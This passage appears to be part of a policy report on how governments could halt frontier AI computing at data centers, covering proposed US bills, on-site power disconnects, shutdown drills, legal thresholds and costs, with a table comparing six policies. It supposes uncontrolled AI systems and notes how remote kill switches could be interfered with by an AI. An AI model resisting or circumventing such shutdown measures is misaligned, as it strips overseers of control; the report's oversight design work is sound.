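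Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a Commerce Department regulator for the most advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None had become law by 4 December.

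All three proposals regulate developers and their models, so they would give the same authority over a site with its own turbines. But an order not to release a model wouldn't by itself stop copies from running inside the company's data centers. A halt would also need a clear order to shut down those copies and someone at the site who could do it.

### A duty that applies whatever the power source

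The British amendment NC12, which requires equipment and exercises, comes closest to such a duty. Its effectiveness at an off-grid site would depend on the details.

The disconnect has to be between the computing halls and everything that can power them, including generators and batteries. At a 100 MW site, one control could open the breakers at all thirty or so load centers, and each breaker should also have a handle in case the control fails. Nobody should be able to close the breakers again through software. The disconnect also has to cut off any batteries in or beside the racks. Lighting and fire protection need a separate supply, as do any cooling pumps that must run while hot equipment cools down.

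A switch that works only by hand, at the site, seems safer than one operated remotely. A government might prefer remote operation, which is roughly what Horn suggested when he proposed giving the military access, because it would save some minutes and wouldn't depend on the staff. But hackers or an AI system could interfere with a remote switch, and a future president could use it to turn off a company without sending anyone to the building. Even a short delay could matter if an AI system at the site were attacking other computers, so staff should be able to cut the network cables at once while they shut down the power.

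Each shift needs a named person with the authority to use the switch without asking the company's management. The law should protect that person from dismissal or a lawsuit for obeying a valid order, and penalize refusal. Staff also need a way to verify that an order is real, since forging one would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor. The weakness is that this person works for the operator and might side with it. The police would then have to go in, but the switch would be labeled and tested already.

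A six-hour shutdown drill once a year would cost a site that rents out its chips 0.07 percent of its annual revenue. For a 100 MW site, which earns about $168,000 to $240,000 an hour, that is $1 million to $1.4 million. A 99 percent uptime target allows almost 88 hours of downtime a year, and the owner could combine the drill with maintenance. An inspector should watch the drill and confirm that the backup generators stay off. Grid-tied sites should warn their utility first and shut down in stages.

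The equipment is cheap too, because most of the breakers are already there. If the extra controls, wiring and tests cost $5 million at a 100 MW site, that would be less than 0.2 percent of the $3.2 billion to $4.5 billion cost of its H100s.

It is harder to define when an official may lawfully order a stop. Somani and colleagues found no agreed thresholds for an emergency response to a loss of control, and waiting for proof could take too long. A law could start with the two emergencies that Barnett and colleagues describe: an AI system that no one controls, and one that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. A senior official with written evidence could order a stop at a named site for up to 72 hours, and only a judge could extend it. The federal order that let PJM call on backup generators in June 2026 also lasted about 72 hours.

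A 72-hour stop would cost the owner of a 100 MW site $12 million to $17 million in lost rentals. The government could afford to compensate the owner if a court later found the order unjustified, and having to pay would discourage careless or vindictive orders. The law should also prohibit orders based on what a company or its users say, and require officials to publish their reasons once it is safe to do so. These rules would not restrain a government that ignored its courts, which is the danger Fisher's islanded sites guard against.

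Vineland shows that an agency relying on owners to wait for approval may not learn for months that they started without it. The safest arrangement would be for building inspectors to test the disconnect before any chips run. Existing sites would have perhaps two years to pass the test. States that exempt islanded suppliers from utility regulation could make the disconnect a condition of the exemption.

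### Comparing the options

The table scores six policies from 0 (almost no help) to 3 (could achieve most of the goal), across sites on and off the grid. The scores are rough judgments. On-site disconnects score best for an emergency stop, and metering scores best for a lasting moratorium because it shows whether closed sites stay closed. Chip tracking is the only policy with more than a marginal effect on undeclared computing, so a government that cared about all three kinds of halt would need at least these three policies. Reporting costs little enough to add to any of them, and it would help regulators identify which sites the other policies should cover.

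| Policy | Emergency stop at a known site | Moratorium on declared sites | Undeclared computing | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | 1 | 3 | 0 | Low compared with the chips | Can't show what the chips are doing |
| Reporting | 1 | 2 | 1 | About $827 a year per site for the survey EIA proposes | Owners with something to hide won't report |
| Permitting | 0 | 1 | 1 | Possibly months of delay, at about $1,750 per H100 each month | Mostly affects new sites, and few permits can carry AI conditions |
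| Connection terms | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low if the site has backup; otherwise $2.40 for each H100-hour lost | Don't apply off the grid, and encourage owners to leave it |
| On-site disconnects | 3 | 2 | 0 | Probably under 0.2 percent of the cost of the chips, plus a few hours of computing a year | Need a cooperative operator or police at the site |
| Chip tracking | 0 | 2 | 2 | Registers and inspectors in many countries | Misses many chips already sold, and can't switch anything off |
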